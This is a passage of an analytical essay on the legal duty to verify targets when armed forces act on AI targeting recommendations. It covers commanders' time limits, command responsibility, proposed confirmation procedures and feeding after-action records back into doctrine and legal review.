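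Wolf compares a program that is wrong in two out of ten recommendations with one wrong in one out of a hundred. A ten-minute check of each recommendation would take nearly 17 hours of staff time per 100 recommendations. If the check catches half the mistakes, it would prevent ten wrongful attacks with the first program and half of one on average with the second. The duty would almost certainly require the check in the first case but might not in the second. A force can't make this comparison without knowing the program's error rate, so Wolf lists measuring that rate as the first precaution when choosing the features a program relies on.

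Many mistakes happen before a recommendation reaches the screen. A program that looks for fighters without uniforms relies on indirect signs, such as frequent changes of phone. These signs only raise the probability that a person belongs to an armed group, and they don't make anyone a lawful target. Somebody has to decide how many signs are enough to mark a person as a fighter. In one of Wolf's examples, people who show every sign are fighters 99% of the time, but only half of all fighters show every sign. A lower threshold would find more of the fighters but also wrongly mark more civilians.

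Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers all of these choices, as well as locating the target. The people who chose the signs and the threshold therefore share the duty with the commander who approves the strike. Locating the target matters because a force can correctly decide that a building is a military objective and then hit a different one, as NATO did when it struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war.

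Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) discusses the missile strike that hit an Iranian girls' school. It cites a New York Times report that internal US investigations called the mistake human error and pointed to outdated data that still labelled the school as military. Intelligence officers were supposed to compare old target data with newer satellite imagery. Journalists later identified the school from public sources, which is good evidence that a check was feasible. The post argues that commanders must assess the reliability of both the data and any AI system that handles them. That is right, but a commander can do little of this alone, so the force has to supply the system's test results.

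### What ninety seconds allows

Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) divides verification into four parts. The attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the target is lawful, and confirm that the object it is about to hit is that target. A commander may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether a particular vehicle is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

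| Part of verification | Before 0247 | During the ninety seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | The partner's staff study the target for 16 hours | The commander can look at another sensor, if one is already watching |
| Assess its reliability | Testers can measure the model's errors | The commander can ask how old the data are and whether the model has changed, but can't test the score |
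| Decide whether the target is lawful | Lawyers can settle which kinds of target qualify | The legal officer can apply this to the reported facts |
| Confirm that this is the target | The partner's staff may have tracked it without a break | The commander can ask when they last saw it |

A commander with 90 seconds to decide has time for very few questions. If the operator takes 15 seconds to read out the recommendation, the legal officer takes 30, and the partner takes 25 to answer one question, 20 seconds remain.

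The best use of that time is to look for evidence the model hasn't used. Wolf distinguishes this from a plausibility test, in which an operator looks at some of the same data and asks whether the result seems right. Suppose recommendations like this one are correct 70% of the time, and a separate sensor confirms 90% of real targets and mistakenly confirms 20% of other objects. If the sensor confirms this target, the odds that the recommendation is correct rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, from 7 to 3 to 10.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 91%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 23%. Approval by an officer who approves 98% of real targets and 98% of everything else leaves the probability at 70%.

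People can complete all four parts of verification before attacking on a machine's recommendation, but Sari argues that when an autonomous weapon chooses its own target, the last part can happen only after activation, and the machine has to do it. The ICRC wants users to be satisfied at activation that every possible strike will be lawful. Sari objects that there is no particular target to verify at that moment. His reading better fits how these weapons work, but it makes the commander depend heavily on tests of how reliably the weapon confirms its targets. Sari suggests that designers could also make a weapon break off whenever an attack would require a judgement it can't make.

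### When a superior is responsible

Command responsibility is a separate form of liability, for failing to stop other people's crimes. Under the treaty text in the ICRC's *Article 86* (1977), superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and didn't take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. The ICRC counts even a non-commissioned officer with a few subordinates as a commander.

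These articles fit the commander at 0247 poorly, because that commander made the decision and would answer for it directly. The model isn't a subordinate and can't commit a breach. They matter more for the colonel one level up. Suppose the colonel learns that officers on the night shift approve every recommendation within ten seconds, without looking at the evidence, and that several strikes have hit civilians. The colonel then has information that calls for action, and could extend the shifts' deadlines, add staff or stop using the model.

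*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) examines a harder case, in which an autonomous system acts so fast that the commander gets no warning before the harm occurs. The paper argues that knowing what a system can do doesn't mean a commander "should have known" what it would do, which is the standard in the statute of the International Criminal Court. A commander may know that a model makes mistakes without having any reason to expect a particular one. There may also be no crime by a subordinate for the commander to answer for. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, but state responsibility doesn't make any individual criminally liable.

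Wolf quotes the Yugoslavia tribunal's statement that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system" to evaluate potential targets. A superior who avoids learning how often the model is wrong would have trouble meeting that standard. The law therefore gives some protection against superiors who keep no records of past errors because such records could make them liable.

### Five procedures and what each one adds

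The Cove proposes five procedures that units could try while they wait for formal doctrine. The table shows whether each one gives the commander new evidence about the target or only adds another signature.

| Procedure | Does it add evidence about the target? | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken confirmation | No | A rule for what to do with each answer |
| Flag for doubtful data | No, but it warns about the model | Making the flag require a second source |
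| Second authority | Only if that person has different evidence | Access to another sensor or analyst |
| Legal script | Yes, if somebody has independent evidence | Letting a "no" stop the strike |
| After-action record | Not for this strike | A finding on what the weapon hit |

In the spoken confirmation, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and a flag showing where the data came from. The commander repeats each one before authorizing the strike. This could alert the commander if, for example, the partner replaced the model the day before. But hearing and repeating a score such as "point nine four" might also make it seem more trustworthy. The operator should also say whether anyone has tested the score on this kind of target in this theatre.

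The second procedure flags a recommendation if the training data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if the model has changed recently. The flag changes only the paperwork and the later review, so the strike can still go ahead. In a coalition that shares one partner's model, nearly every recommendation would carry the flag, and officers would probably stop noticing it. Separate flags for a partner's model and for an untested update would be more useful.

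A second authority would have to approve strikes that exceed a set risk to civilians or rely on a partner's recommendation. A second officer looking at the same screen is likely to miss the same mistake, and each officer may assume that the other has checked. It would be better to give the second officer a different feed and ask for an opinion before revealing the model's answer. The Cove proposes that each unit set a maximum delay, which would limit how much the second officer could check.

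The legal script is the strongest of the five because its first question is whether the target is lawful on the verification the unit holds, independent of the AI. The other questions cover expected civilian harm, the source of the data, Australian rules of engagement, and what the legal officer would ask with ten more seconds. Five questions in thirty seconds leaves six seconds each. Lawyers could answer much of the rules of engagement question before the shift, leaving more time for the first. The Cove doesn't specify what happens if the answer to the first question is no. Unless other evidence arrives in time, the commander should refuse the strike.

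The after-action record lists the model, the confidence score, the evidence used to verify the target and any data flags. Many records together could give later commanders the error rate they need, although each record comes too late to help with the strike it describes.

### The case against more checks

Checking a recommendation can lead to deaths if the enemy is about to attack. Suppose a commander has a minute to check what may be a rocket launcher. The check would catch half of any mistakes, and a mistaken strike would kill four civilians. The delay would let a real launcher escape one time in ten, and an escaped launcher would kill five people. If 30% of such recommendations are wrong, the check saves 0.6 lives on average and loses 0.35. If only 5% are wrong, it saves 0.1 and loses about 0.48. Acting quickly can therefore be the more careful choice when the model is reliable, though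 the duty to verify involves more than counting lives.

The argument is much weaker when the force sets its own deadline. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party can't create time pressure by choosing a fast AI-enabled method and then use that pressure to excuse a failure to take precautions. This also limits Wolf's weighing of costs, which such a force could otherwise use to excuse almost any omission. The Cove never explains why the window at 0247 is ninety seconds. The deadline is real if a launcher is about to fire, but if the next target on the list is only waiting, the commander should take more time.

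A better argument for relying on machines is that refusing an accurate one may breach the duty to take precautions. Wolf points out that AI won't necessarily produce more false targets than people do, and that the choice of method is a precaution. If analysts working alone wrongly approve 8% of the civilian objects they examine as targets and the software wrongly flags 4%, a force that could easily use the software would need a good reason not to. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues more broadly that AI is making the law of targeting more mechanical and objective. Courts might eventually expect a reasonable commander to consult such software.

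That would be an argument for using the software, not for approving everything it recommends. If an independent check catches half of its false targets, the 4% falls to 2%. The comparison also has to hold where the force is fighting, and ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that operators can't reliably tell in real time when a program is failing in new surroundings.

The objection about blame is the hardest to answer. An officer with ninety seconds and no access to the model may take responsibility for a decision that other people effectively made. Responsible Statecraft argues that such an officer verifies nothing and only ratifies a recommendation "whose premises they cannot inspect". That claim is too broad, because an officer can verify a target without understanding the model. A clear live picture of a launcher is good evidence however the software found it. The criticism is fair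 when the model's output is the only evidence, as with a name drawn from phone records.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) offers a partial answer: commanders can build enough confidence in a system beforehand to delegate to it within set limits. A commander who has trained with the model for months and seen where it fails has much more control at 0247 than one who first uses it that night. The Lieber Institute adds that a human decision-maker needs the authority to reject a recommendation, as well as time, information and understanding. The Cove tells readers, "You can say no." A junior officer will find that easier if headquarters counts a justified refusal as good work. If the deadline made checking impossible, investigators should look first at whoever set it.

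### Getting the results back to doctrine and the reviewers

The Cove proposes that units send their after-action records to the formation above them, which would combine the records and pass the lessons to doctrine writers. It also proposes that Australia publish a trigger for reviewing decision-support software again while it is in service. The legal debate it cites is about models that developers update, retrain or replace. The records could provide a second trigger by showing that an unchanged model is making more mistakes than reviewers expected.

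Suppose reviewers approved the model on the basis that at most 5% of its recommendations would be wrong, and a formation knows the outcomes of 60 recommendations. On average, it would expect no more than three mistakes. The formation could ask for a new review if it finds eight or more. If the true error rate were 5%, it would find that many only about 1% of the time. If the true rate had risen to 15%, the rule would detect the problem about 70% of the time. A lower threshold would detect it more often but cause more false alarms.

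Records of approved strikes are useful only if somebody also finds out what each weapon hit. A record that lists only the model, the score and the approval can show that officers followed the procedure even if every target was wrong. Units should also record the recommendations they refuse. Otherwise, if a careful unit rejected most of the model's mistakes, the model would look more accurate than it is, and the next unit might trust it too much.

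If the results show that most of the mistakes involve buildings, the formation commander can order units that day to stop relying on the model for buildings. The legal reviewers then have to decide whether their approval still holds. The partner's engineers may be the only people who can correct the model, so Australia would need an agreement that lets it send them its records and see their test results. Without one, Australian reviewers could restrict the model's use but couldn't tell whether the next version was better.

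Doctrine writers would act last. The Cove proposes a grid for Australian targeting doctrine that combines five phases of targeting, three speeds of decision and three roles for AI, with a procedure for each combination. That makes 45 combinations, so 60 records would average barely more than one each. Writers should start with the few combinations that units face most often, such as an urgent strike recommended by a machine. They would also have to tell reviewers about any new procedure, because a review that assumed a second sensor would no longer cover units whose manual let them strike without one.
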